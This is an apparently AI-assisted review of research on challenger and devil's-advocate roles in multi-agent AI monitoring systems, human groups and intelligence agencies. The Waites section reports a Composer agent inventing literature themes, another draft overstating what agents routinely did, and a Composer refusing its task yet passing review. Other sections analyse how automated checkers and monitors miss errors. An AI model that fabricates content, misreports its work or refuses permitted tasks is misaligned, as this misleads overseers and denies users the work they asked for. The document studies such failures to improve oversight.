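An agent that compares claims with sources can also do its job honestly whether or not it finds an error. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, built a document-writing system in which a Composer writes drafts from source documents. A Corroborator then checks the claims against those sources, and a Critic judges whether the draft is clear and complete without seeing the sources. The Critic has no tool that can open them, so no instruction or argument can get it to read them.

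Waites keeps the evidence from the Critic because a reviewer who knows the evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. In a monitoring system, a reviewer without the evidence would read the assessment much as the supervisor will, and could point out unexplained conclusions. It could not tell if someone had left out the heat wave, so it can't replace the Corroborator.

The Corroborator rejected 381 of 733 documents (52%) for containing at least one unsupported claim. One draft described something the agents had done once, at a user's direction, as their routine behaviour, the kind of exaggeration a monitoring system needs to catch. In another project, the Composer had to write a literature review from a search transcript of only titles, authors and snippets. It invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. A plain bibliography then passed the Corroborator,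 but the Critic gave it 28 out of 100. A draft in which the Composer refused the task and proposed four alternatives got 85, the pass mark.

These examples are encouraging, but Waites did not compare the system with one that lacked the separation, and no outsider checked whether the rejected drafts contained fabrications. Waites treats the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign of quality control, but random decisions would produce the same split. The Critic's scores rose by an average of 24.9 points from first draft to last, but some of that rise is built in, because the Critic gave both scores and revision continued until a draft reached 85. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, and the system itself drafted the paper under Waites's direction. Waites presents the results as a reason to run controlled experiments, which is about all they can support. They do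 show that this kind of checking is affordable, at an average of 29 cents per completed project.

### A sceptic with a stopping rule

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, a system that tests research claims against published papers. An Advocate looks for support and a Skeptic looks for objections, and neither sees the other's work. An Arbitrator then labels each claim supported, contested, refuted or unknown. A claim can count as supported only if it comes with a short word-for-word quote from a paper's abstract.

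The Skeptic's objections count even if they don't cite a passage. This puts the burden of proof on the claim, which suits scientific caution. A monitoring system should probably require evidence for objections too, because a baseless one can lead a coordinator to dismiss a real danger.

VerifyAgent also has a rule for when to end the debate. After each round, the program counts the claims whose label changed or whose confidence moved by more than 0.10, then divides by the total number of claims, using the larger total if it changed. If the result is at least 10%, there is another round. With 20 claims, three changes (15%) would lead to another round, while one change (5%) would end the debate.

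Eze tested the system on 40 hypotheses about AI, using the model DeepSeek-R1-32B in every role. The system marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for a debate in which both sides had the same instructions. But a single model criticising its own work marked 20.1%, so most of that difference didn't require a separate Skeptic. Contesting more claims also doesn't make a system more accurate, and Eze had no correct answers to measure accuracy against. An automatic audit found a hallucination rate of 21.7% for the system and 25.9% for the self-critic, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.61).

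The stopping rule cut model calls to 8.3 per run, compared with 19.5 for a fixed three rounds. But the test made stopping easy, because a stand-in for the human user answered every question by saying it had nothing to add, and nothing changed after the first round in 36 of the 40 runs. The system stopped with more than 30% of the claims unresolved in 77.5% of runs. With three fixed rounds, this happened in 85% of runs, so arguing for longer over the same evidence would not have solved the problem.

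A more worrying gap for monitoring is that the rule counts changes only in claims that appear in both rounds with exactly the same wording, so it leaves out any that are new, reworded or missing. If the challenger in the water example added the heat wave as a new claim, and the other claims had not yet changed, the rule would register no change and the discussion could end just as the most important fact came up. A better rule would count every new piece of evidence as a reason to continue.

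### Searching, and searches that fail

A challenger that searches for information can find what every specialist missed. The HiddenBench discussions give some idea of how. Li and colleagues found that agents in the most successful groups said when a point was new to them, asked for missing facts and gave reasons for disagreeing. Agents in weaker groups agreed on an option before they had shared their private facts. This fits the Consilience tests, where asking for new facts mattered more than challenging the leading answer.

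In those tests, though, one of the agents already had the missing fact. None of these experiments measured how well a challenger finds evidence that nobody in the group has, such as a weather report. UNU's Devil's Advocate searches the web for such evidence, but UNU reports no accuracy tests.

A search can also fail without anyone noticing. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes a system that researched questions such as whether to rewrite a company's Python software in Rust, another programming language. An Advocate argued in favour, a Skeptic argued against, and a Synthesizer read both briefs and was meant to write a balanced analysis, but the analyses kept favouring the Advocate. Each of the Advocate's searches returned three or four solid data points, while the Skeptic's search terms matched the data poorly and returned a single generic result. The Synthesizer saw only the finished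 briefs, so it gave more weight to the one with better sources. No step produced an error message, and an engineer found the fault only by reading the raw search results.

This is one anecdote from a company that sells monitoring tools, but the same thing could happen in any system where the coordinator sees a challenger's conclusions without its searches. A weak objection might mean that the assessment is sound or that the challenger's tools worked poorly. If the weather query in the water example had failed, the challenger might not have objected, and the supervisor would have received the 11% estimate with the challenger's apparent support. The challenger's report should therefore list what it searched for and how many useful results it found. An ordinary program could then warn the coordinator when one side had much less evidence than the other.

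### When the challenger has the same blind spots

A working search helps only if the challenger runs it. If the challenger and coordinator run on the same model, the challenger may overlook the weather for the same reason the coordinator did. Giving the challenger a different role or personality in its instructions doesn't change the model's knowledge or the mistakes it tends to make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the effect in models that grade other models' answers. A grader accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. A challenger that makes the same mistake as the coordinator would likewise approve it, and the supervisor would take the approval as confirmation.

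Shared errors also make a panel of reviewers worth less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

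*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For ten judges that is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. With the same correlation, a coordinator and a challenger would be worth about 1.7 judges, and no number of extra challengers could bring the total above 4.8.

Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and decision models, another type of automated judge.

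The most direct test of a second model is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which used 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had done the work, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a top model of a different kind raised this to 56.7%. The two kinds of reviewer noticed different things, and both found only 41.2% of the errors that at least one of them found.

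However, the different model may simply have been a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by that top model, and a cheaper different model did no better than the original one. On this evidence, a challenger should run on a different model that is also a strong reviewer. Even then it will miss a lot, since the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

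### Challenging only the doubtful cases

Since a challenge takes time and can turn a right answer into a wrong one, it may be better to use it only when the first answer is uncertain. Baba and Chudziak (2026) tried this in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, using 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. A model labelled each pair according to whether one statement supports the other, attacks it or does neither, and estimated its own confidence. If the confidence was too low, two agents each argued for one of the two most likely labels, and a stronger model decided between them.

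The scores below are macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights the three labels equally, regardless of how common each one is.

| Arrangement | Share of pairs debated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 0% | 0.562 |
| Debate on the least certain pairs | 14% | 0.585 |
| Debate on a wider set | 48% | 0.571 |
| Debate on everything | 100% | 0.561 |
| Stronger model alone | 0% | 0.578 |

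Debating the least certain 14% of essays helped slightly, while debating all of them was no better than having no debate. Baba and Chudziak chose the 14% setting after seeing how each setting performed on these same essays, which inflates the result. The stronger model also judged the debates, so some of the gain may come from giving it the hard cases rather than from the debate itself. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that debate works only at the right time and with a suitable structure, and that voting is often preferable otherwise.

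This approach relies on the first model's confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence never reaches the challenger. The coordinator in the water example might have reported its 11% with high confidence, because nothing indicated a problem with its multiplication. Reviewing a random sample of the answers that skip the challenger would help, as it would with a threshold for serious findings.

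## Does a challenger improve the judgement of human groups?

Tests with AI agents showed little benefit from a challenger that only disagrees. Researchers have studied the same role in groups of people for more than fifty years, with somewhat better results. Groups generally decide better with an assigned devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice, although people who really disagree seem to help more than people assigned to disagree. In a 2026 trial, an AI whose roles included devil's advocate helped more groups reach the right answer but did not reduce the number that agreed on a wrong one.

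### A critic or a rival plan

The early research was about business strategy. Managers often adopt their staff experts' plan without examining the assumptions behind it. Researchers compared this "expert approach" with two ways of adding conflict. A devil's advocate criticises the plan. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason made known in a 1969 study, somebody also builds a rival plan on different assumptions, and the group hears the case for each. Cosier, a management researcher, suggested that the benefit might come from questioning the assumptions, in which case a critic would be enough.

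In the water example, the challenger acted as a critic. Dialectical inquiry would require a complete alternative account, such as a heat wave and a contractor working late, for the supervisor to compare with the contamination theory.

Research on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had produced conflicting results before the experiment in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*. Its subjects proposed strategies for a company after receiving expert advice, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, on paper or on video. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled such studies statistically and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of them, so the reviewers' conclusions depended partly on how they combined the evidence.

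Later experiments tend to favour the devil's advocate. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, gave groups a case problem to solve face to face or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups with dialectical inquiry or expert advice. Groups that worked by computer considered more solutions than those that met face to face, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

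Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour the devil's advocate, while case studies and field studies in companies support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments also used students, while the field studies used practising managers with a leader in charge. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) was among the exceptions, as a laboratory study of middle managers. The experiments are better evidence of cause, because a company that tries dialectical inquiry on a real decision can't also make the same decision without it.

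### Playing the part and meaning it

A devil's advocate may not believe the objections they raise, and the rest of the group usually knows this. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether this matters by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates.

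The first kind of advocate argued for something they believed and still had less effect, so being assigned the role apparently weakens the argument. An earlier study found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Perhaps people who answer objections that nobody seems to mean feel they have tested their opinion, even though they have only repeated their reasons for it.

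Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether disagreement or a devil's advocate reduces this tendency. The experimenters put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option at the start, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement prevented one-sided searching better than the devil's advocate did. Confidence was part of the explanation, plausibly because a group that feels sure has little reason to look for evidence against itself.

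The two kinds of dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to stay with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. The tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. A monitoring team that has spent a week pursuing one suspect can make the same mistake if it continues after the evidence stops pointing to that suspect.

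| | What they compared | What they measured | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valacich and Schwenk | Devil's advocate, dialectical inquiry, expert advice | Solutions considered and quality of the choice | Devil's advocate |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissenter, three kinds of devil's advocate | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissenter |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Real disagreement, devil's advocate | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement |
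| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Real disagreement and devil's advocate, separately and together | Staying with a losing course | Both together |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a devil's advocate can be better than unchallenged expert advice and still be worse than a sincere dissenter. The remaining conflict is over whether the role can backfire, as it did in the study that preceded Nemeth's. That study measured what people thought about, while Valacich and Schwenk measured what groups chose, so both findings could be correct for their own tasks.

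An organisation can get sincere disagreement by choosing people who already hold different views, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did, but not by ordering people to disagree.

### An AI facilitator in 138 groups

Córdova and colleagues gave the role to an AI and measured whether groups found the right answer. They recruited 414 people online, formed 138 groups of three and randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions. In the first, groups had no facilitator. In the second, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only they saw. In the third, one AI facilitator wrote to the whole group.

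Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and the best was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everybody saw four attributes, and each member also saw two that nobody else did, so this was a hidden profile. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings and the other two candidates had three each, but only one of A's four was visible to everyone. Before the discussion, each member's own information favoured a different candidate.

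The task was easier than most hidden profiles because one member started with the right answer. Unaided groups chose A 32.6% of the time, about as often as if they had adopted a random member's first choice.

The facilitator could do three things. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a candidate the group was neglecting. It decided when to speak in five steps:

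1. A program checked the chat for new messages every 10 seconds.
2. When there was one, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score was 70 or below, the facilitator stayed silent.
4. If it was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind, with a limit of 75 words.
5. If somebody had posted in the meantime, the program threw the message away and started again.

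GPT-5 was instructed to raise the score for a summary when there were parallel discussions or repeated points, and the score for a nudge when a member had been silent for eight to ten messages. Quick agreement without any objection raised the score for the devil's advocate, while active disagreement lowered it. Each score fell if the discussion had only just begun or the facilitator had recently done the same thing. For example, if three members settled on candidate C within a minute or two, the devil's advocate might score 85 and the other two options 40, and the group would get an argument for A or B.

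GPT-5 could use only the ratings that members had mentioned, but it also had a list of which attributes each member had information on, such as teaching and mentorship. A facilitator in an ordinary meeting wouldn't have such a list, but the coordinator of a monitoring system would have an equivalent one, showing which specialist reads which stream.

### More agreement, right and wrong

Each kind of facilitator raised the share of groups that unanimously chose A from 32.6% (15 of 46) to 56.5% (26 of 46). When Córdova and colleagues combined the two conditions, the odds of success were 2.69 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 5.64). They describe this as a medium-sized effect (Cohen's *h* = 0.49). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small or very large.

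A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator could raise the score by improving members' judgement or by helping them agree. Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as without one, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. The only whole numbers of groups that fit those ratios and their confidence intervals are 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private ones and 38 with a shared one. Subtracting the correct groups from these totals gives the rest of this table.

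| Outcome, out of 46 groups | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate, or all agreed wrongly | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Votes were split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The facilitators mostly turned split votes into unanimous ones. This was an improvement, since most of the extra agreement was on the right candidate. But a devil's advocate is supposed to stop groups from agreeing on a wrong answer, and slightly more groups agreed on a wrong candidate, though the increase is small enough to be chance.

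An exploratory analysis suggests the same thing. In 28 of the unaided groups, at most one member had seen enough ratings to know that A was ahead, and 6 of those groups chose A. With a facilitator, 25 of 56 such groups did. In the groups that chose A, some members must have voted for it without seeing the facts that made it the best choice. They may have trusted a colleague who had seen them. That led to the right choice here, but the same trust would lead a group to the wrong choice if the colleague were wrong.

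When the evidence is unclear, a monitoring system that turns a split among its specialists into a unanimous verdict can hide a disagreement that the supervisor needs to know about. The job-candidate task was different because it had a right answer that a group could reach in eight minutes, the typical length of a discussion.

### Private messages and public ones

The two kinds of facilitator led to the same number of correct groups, but possibly in different ways. Groups with private facilitators were about half as likely as unaided groups to repeat facts that everyone already had, after adjusting for how much they talked. With a shared facilitator, members revealed an average of 2.3 of their private facts about candidate A, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. The average with private facilitators was 1.9, and the difference from unaided groups could be due to chance. There were six such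 facts, so even groups with a shared facilitator left most of them unsaid on average.

The private and shared conditions did not differ significantly on either measure, so these routes are only a possibility. People did prefer the shared facilitator, rating it higher on seven of eight questions. On the eighth, whether the facilitator raised useful alternatives, the difference was too small to be sure of. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member was getting different messages. Neither kind of facilitator changed how much mental effort people reported.

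### Which of the three interventions worked?

The trial can't show whether a challenger by itself improves a group's judgement, because every facilitated group had a facilitator that could do all three. No group had only a devil's advocate or only summaries. The share of people who saw each kind of message also varied a lot.

| Share of participants who saw at least one | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
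|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 100% |
| Devil's advocate message | 56% | 76% |
| Nudge | 22% | 59% |

Comparing the groups that met the devil's advocate with those that didn't wouldn't isolate its effect either. The facilitator played devil's advocate when a group agreed quickly, and groups that agree quickly may differ from others in how often they are right. If the devil's advocate appeared mostly in groups that were already likely to be wrong, it could look harmful even if it helped. To separate the effects, experimenters would have to randomly assign the kinds of message each group gets. Testing every combination of the three kinds would take eight conditions.

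There is some reason to suspect that the summaries caused the effect. Nearly everyone saw one, and GPT-5 was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. The participants knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the right choice, so each summary was close to a running score. People deciding whether a city's water is safe have no such score. The summaries could also explain why groups agreed more often, because members who see the same count have less to argue about.

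In an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, cited by Córdova and colleagues, an AI facilitator led groups to share more information but did not reliably make them more accurate. Neither this experiment nor the newer trial studied people who work together. The participants in the newer trial were strangers who met once, by text, and the trial had no comparison group with a trained human facilitator.

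### Juniors, seniors and an AI that objects

People in real organisations may stay quiet because disagreeing with a superior is risky. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested whether an AI devil's advocate makes it easier to disagree. They put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured safe choices and the junior's favoured bold ones. The experimenters told the seniors they would decide whether the junior got a bonus, but everyone received the same pay in the end.

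Each group made two decisions, whom to promote and which contractor to hire, one with AI and one without. About every eight messages, GPT-4o questioned the majority's view, starting with a point of agreement and then gently raising a doubt. With AI, juniors' average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7, and seniors' rose from 5.72 to 6.19. Juniors felt slightly safer speaking up, and average mental workload rose from 3.93 to 4.12, but neither change was significant.

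The same research group then tried to protect juniors more directly. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system in which a junior can send the AI a private message. The AI rewrites the message and posts it as its own opinion, mixed in with objections it has generated, so the seniors can't tell which came from the junior. The group expected this to make juniors feel safer.

A challenger worsened the groups' judgement in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 96 people in 24 groups. Half of the groups had an AI that raised only its own objections, and the other half had one that also relayed the junior member's. The table gives the junior members' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

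| | No AI | AI's own objections | AI also relays the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Felt time pressure | 3.92 | 4.50 | 4.92 |

Juniors whose views went through the AI saw the seniors ignore those views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors wrote somewhat more, but they also had to study the task, write private messages and wait up to eight turns for the AI to post them. Their mental demand and time pressure rose in the main analysis, while the seniors' experience hardly changed.

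The 2025 and 2026 papers almost certainly share participants. For the AI that made only its own objections, the averages and standard deviations for feeling safe match to two decimal places for both seniors and juniors, and some interview quotations are nearly identical. The papers should therefore count as one experiment with 24 juniors, 12 for each kind of AI, not a finding and its replication.

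The overlap also explains why juniors in the table seem to have felt slightly less comfortable when the AI made its own objections. The "No AI" column averages all 24 juniors. In the 2025 paper, the 12 who met this kind of AI started at 3.67 and rose to 4.08. If they are the same people, the other 12 must have started at about 4.83, and they fell to 3.17. With so few juniors, only the fall is large enough to take seriously.

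Neither paper shows that decisions improved. The tasks had no right answer, and the groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. An AI that objects may make a junior feel less alone, but the group's decision can stay the same.

### Reading a machine's objections alone

The supervisor of a monitoring system is under less pressure to conform than all these people, because nobody in the room outranks the supervisor and there is no existing majority. There are also no colleagues whose private knowledge an objection might bring out. An objection can only prompt the supervisor to remember something relevant, such as a contractor's visit to the treatment plant, or to order a check. It is therefore likely to be more useful if it ends with a specific question than if it only expresses doubt.

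The supervisor is more like the participants in studies who read or watched a critique without debating it themselves. Fjermestad found that results differ between passive and active participation, so a benefit seen in a group discussion may not carry over to a written report. Letting the supervisor question the challenger would make the supervisor's participation more active but would take more time.

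People may ignore the challenger in both settings. One senior in the 2025 experiment found the AI's objections a useful trigger at first but tended to ignore them as the discussion went on. A supervisor who finds a list of objections under every assessment could easily do the same. Lee and colleagues suggest asking each member for a short reply to the AI's objection before the group votes. A monitoring system could likewise ask the supervisor to answer the most serious objection in a sentence before approving a boil-water notice, but not so often that the answers become automatic.

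The research on sincere dissent suggests that disagreement between specialist agents is a better source of objections than an agent instructed to object. If the hospital specialist concludes from its own records that the vomiting is due to heat, while the water specialist concludes that the supply is contaminated, they really disagree, and each has evidence. Neither is arguing a position because it was assigned to, though the disagreement isn't sincere in the human sense. The supervisor should see each conclusion under the specialist's name, separately from the objections the challenger was told to look for, and before a coordinator combines the two into a single verdict.

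## What happened when intelligence services made dissent someone's job?

The experiments on dissent lasted minutes or hours, but Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, has had an office whose job is to disagree with it for about fifty years. In September 2023 the head of that office reportedly warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, but Aman kept its view that Hamas wanted quiet. This suggests that a challenger achieves little unless someone has to respond. But being right in this case doesn't show that the office's warnings were usually worth acting on.

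### From the 1973 war to a permanent dissenter

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in October 1973. The Agranat Commission, which investigated, found that Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, had ample warning but explained it away (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). Aman was committed to what Israelis call the *conceptzia*, or "concept", which held that Egypt would not attack until it had a strong enough air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The concept assumed that Egypt would fight only if it could win, but President Sadat wanted a war damaging enough to force Israel to negotiate. Oren's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* notes that the commission also faulted the government for relying on a single agency.

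One result was the Devil's Advocate Unit, also called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be true". Its head, a colonel, reported directly to the chief of Aman, which gave the unit some independence from the research department whose assessments it challenged.

The arrangement was still fragile. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli think tank INSS of a 2023 book about the unit, describes an uneven record over five decades. According to the book, the unit was most effective when the chief of Aman trusted its head. Attacking colleagues' work strained the unit's relations with them, and those colleagues' assessments often gave it no clear target because they were too vague or mixed too many claims together. Similar efforts in Israel's other two main intelligence services failed. Hanauer and Connell report that by 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few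 reservists.

The unit had some successes. When Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000, Aman expected serious violence, while the unit expected the militant group Hezbollah to keep the border quiet, which it mostly did until 2006. During the 2006 war, the unit argued that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles, and naval intelligence denied it. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* cites this as a case where the unit made an impact. The unit was right, but an Israeli ship still sailed off Lebanon with its anti-missile system switched off, and a missile killed four people on board.

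### Four warnings in September 2023

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on the unit's warnings before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The head of the unit sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26. He made the same case at an annual assessment meeting on September 26 and at a weekly debate before the chief of Aman the next day. He argued that Hamas had reasons to act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

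This account draws on a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he already knew what had happened. By his account, the warning was also general, saying "soon" without giving a date or place. The headline of another Channel 12 report, cited by Hanauer and Connell, quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". The real attack was far larger. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that thousands of fighters used more than 60 routes into Israel, where planners had expected at most eight, and that the attack left about 1,200 people dead and 251 taken hostage. So the unit seems to have been right about what Hamas wanted, but a general who fully believed the warning would still have had to work out what to prepare for.

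A more specific warning came from a junior analyst, a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Dissent was not her assigned role. Fabian reports in *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* that her unit issued a dossier on September 19 describing how Hamas was training for a large-scale invasion. She then sent an email saying that Hamas had already practised the plan. The intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guards the Gaza border, dismissed her warnings as "completely imaginary".

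The officer disputes that he ignored the analyst. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* describes a court petition in which he says he ordered the search for Hamas's exercises and started a discussion to test the division's assumptions. But he did not invite the analyst to the discussion, and he scheduled it for after the Jewish holidays. Hamas attacked on the last of them, Simchat Torah. Sincere dissenters did better than assigned ones in the laboratory, but this analyst, who was sincere and had detailed evidence, had no more success than the official dissenter.

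### Five signs in one night

The failure on the night before the attack was of another kind. Five warning signs reached Aman and the army's Southern Command, according to the military investigation that Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* summarises. The military censor kept most of the details secret for about three years. Ynet's *עכשיו ניתן לפרסם* ("Now It Can Be Published") then listed the signs:

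- Dozens of SIM cards came on in Gaza.
- Hamas's rocket units made unusual movements.
- Its anti-tank units showed signs of activity.
- Something was happening around senior Hamas figures.
- There was unusual activity near a bunker belonging to Muhammad Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing.

Officers found an innocent explanation for most of this. JNS's *How Israel’s brightest minds failed to sound the alarm* reports that Hamas had switched on Israeli SIM cards before, including at Passover in 2022, and no attack had followed. Leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting had also suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, which would give those leaders a reason to take precautions. Other signs that night suggested routine activity. Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* reports that no single sign meant much to the military, but that it was unusual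 to get so many together.

Few people could see all the signs together, because Aman limited who knew about them to protect its sources. Senior officers received only parts of the picture. An Air Force intelligence officer noticed odd activity among Hamas's drones, a sign not on Ynet's list of five, and reported it to Aman. But Aman did not tell the Air Force about the SIM cards, according to Ilnai (2025), in *How the Israeli Air Force was caught completely off guard by Hamas*. At about 4:45 a.m., the Air Force received orders to send one more drone at once and to have two helicopters in the south by 8 a.m. Nobody there asked why, and the attack began at about 6:30.

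Ynetnews reports that the investigators concluded an alert would have been likely if a single authority had seen everything. Fabian's more cautious account is that a full picture might have led commanders to prepare for a limited attack, but not for a war.

### Why fixing one failure would not have fixed the other

Hanauer and Connell contrast the attack with September 11, 2001, when US agencies failed to connect what they knew. In Israel, they argue, analysts made the connections and leaders refused to see them. That describes the September before the attack well, but on the night of the attack the military also failed to bring the signs together, much as the US agencies had.

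A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two failures made each other worse. Suppose Aman's concept implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major attack on a given night, and accepting the September challenge would raise that to 1 in 500. Suppose also that the signs are independent and each is three times as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. Five signs then multiply the odds of an attack by 3⁵, or 243.

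| Chance of an attack that night | Aman keeps its concept | Aman accepts the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| An officer sees one sign | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| An officer sees all five | 2.4% | 33% |

Most commanders would wake the border troops only at the last figure. The five signs were probably weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because one Hamas exercise could have caused several of them, just as the heat wave explained two signs in the water example. Even so, a coordinator that combines every sign can reach a reassuring answer if it starts from an assumption that nobody has seriously re-examined. A supervisor who accepts a challenge can also miss the attack if the signs never reach them together.

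### Team B, a challenger with too much influence?

The opposite problem arose in the United States in 1976. Critics of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought it underestimated the Soviet Union. The agency's director, William Colby, had refused to let outsiders write a competing assessment, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Sixteen outside experts in three teams received the same classified data as the agency. The name Team B now usually refers to the team on Soviet strategy and objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Team B wrote its own assessment, so the exercise was closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy.

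Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had misread their intentions. People leaked its findings to the press, and the official estimate that followed drew heavily on them.

Scholars still disagree about whether Team B was right. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, later judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that the errors always overstated the danger. Pipes maintained that later evidence proved the team right about Soviet nuclear strategy, and the historian Derek Leebaert agreed, while conceding that it had made mistakes. Richard Betts, a political scientist, thought the two sides had partly been answering different questions. Soviet plans for fighting a war were clearly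 offensive, as Team B said, but plenty of evidence showed that Soviet leaders badly wanted to avoid one.

Paul Warnke, an arms control official, complained that everyone on the panel had made a career of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm. Their dissent was sincere, but they all dissented in the same direction, so they were unlikely to notice when the team exaggerated.

### A correct warning is not a track record

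When decision-makers in Israel and the United States had to choose whether to listen to their challengers, they needed to know how often such a challenger is right. It is easy to see afterwards that Israel should have listened and the United States should not have.

Two hypothetical units each warned of war in the month before the only attack in ten years. The first issued warnings in 6 of the 120 months and the second in 60. If the warnings had come at random, the first would have had a 5% chance of warning in the right month and the second a 50% chance. The successful warning is therefore much better evidence of skill in the first unit, but a newspaper report of it would look the same for both.

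The problem is worse for an official devil's advocate, because the job partly determines what the advocate says. When Aman believed that Hamas wanted quiet, a unit employed to argue the opposite would tend to say that Hamas wanted a fight, whatever the evidence. The reasons the unit gave in September 2023 matter more than its objection, because others could check whether the Saudi talks were changing Hamas's position.

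The public record contains examples of the unit's challenges but no full count. In 2008 the unit's head reportedly said that its contrary assessments had not often turned out to be right. The unit could still be worthwhile if, for example, one challenge in twenty prevented a disaster and the other nineteen took a few days' work each. The Leiden blog makes a similar case for accepting more false alarms when the alternative is failing to foresee a war. But moving troops or evacuating towns costs much more than a few days' analysis, so the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what people would have to do in response to a challenge.

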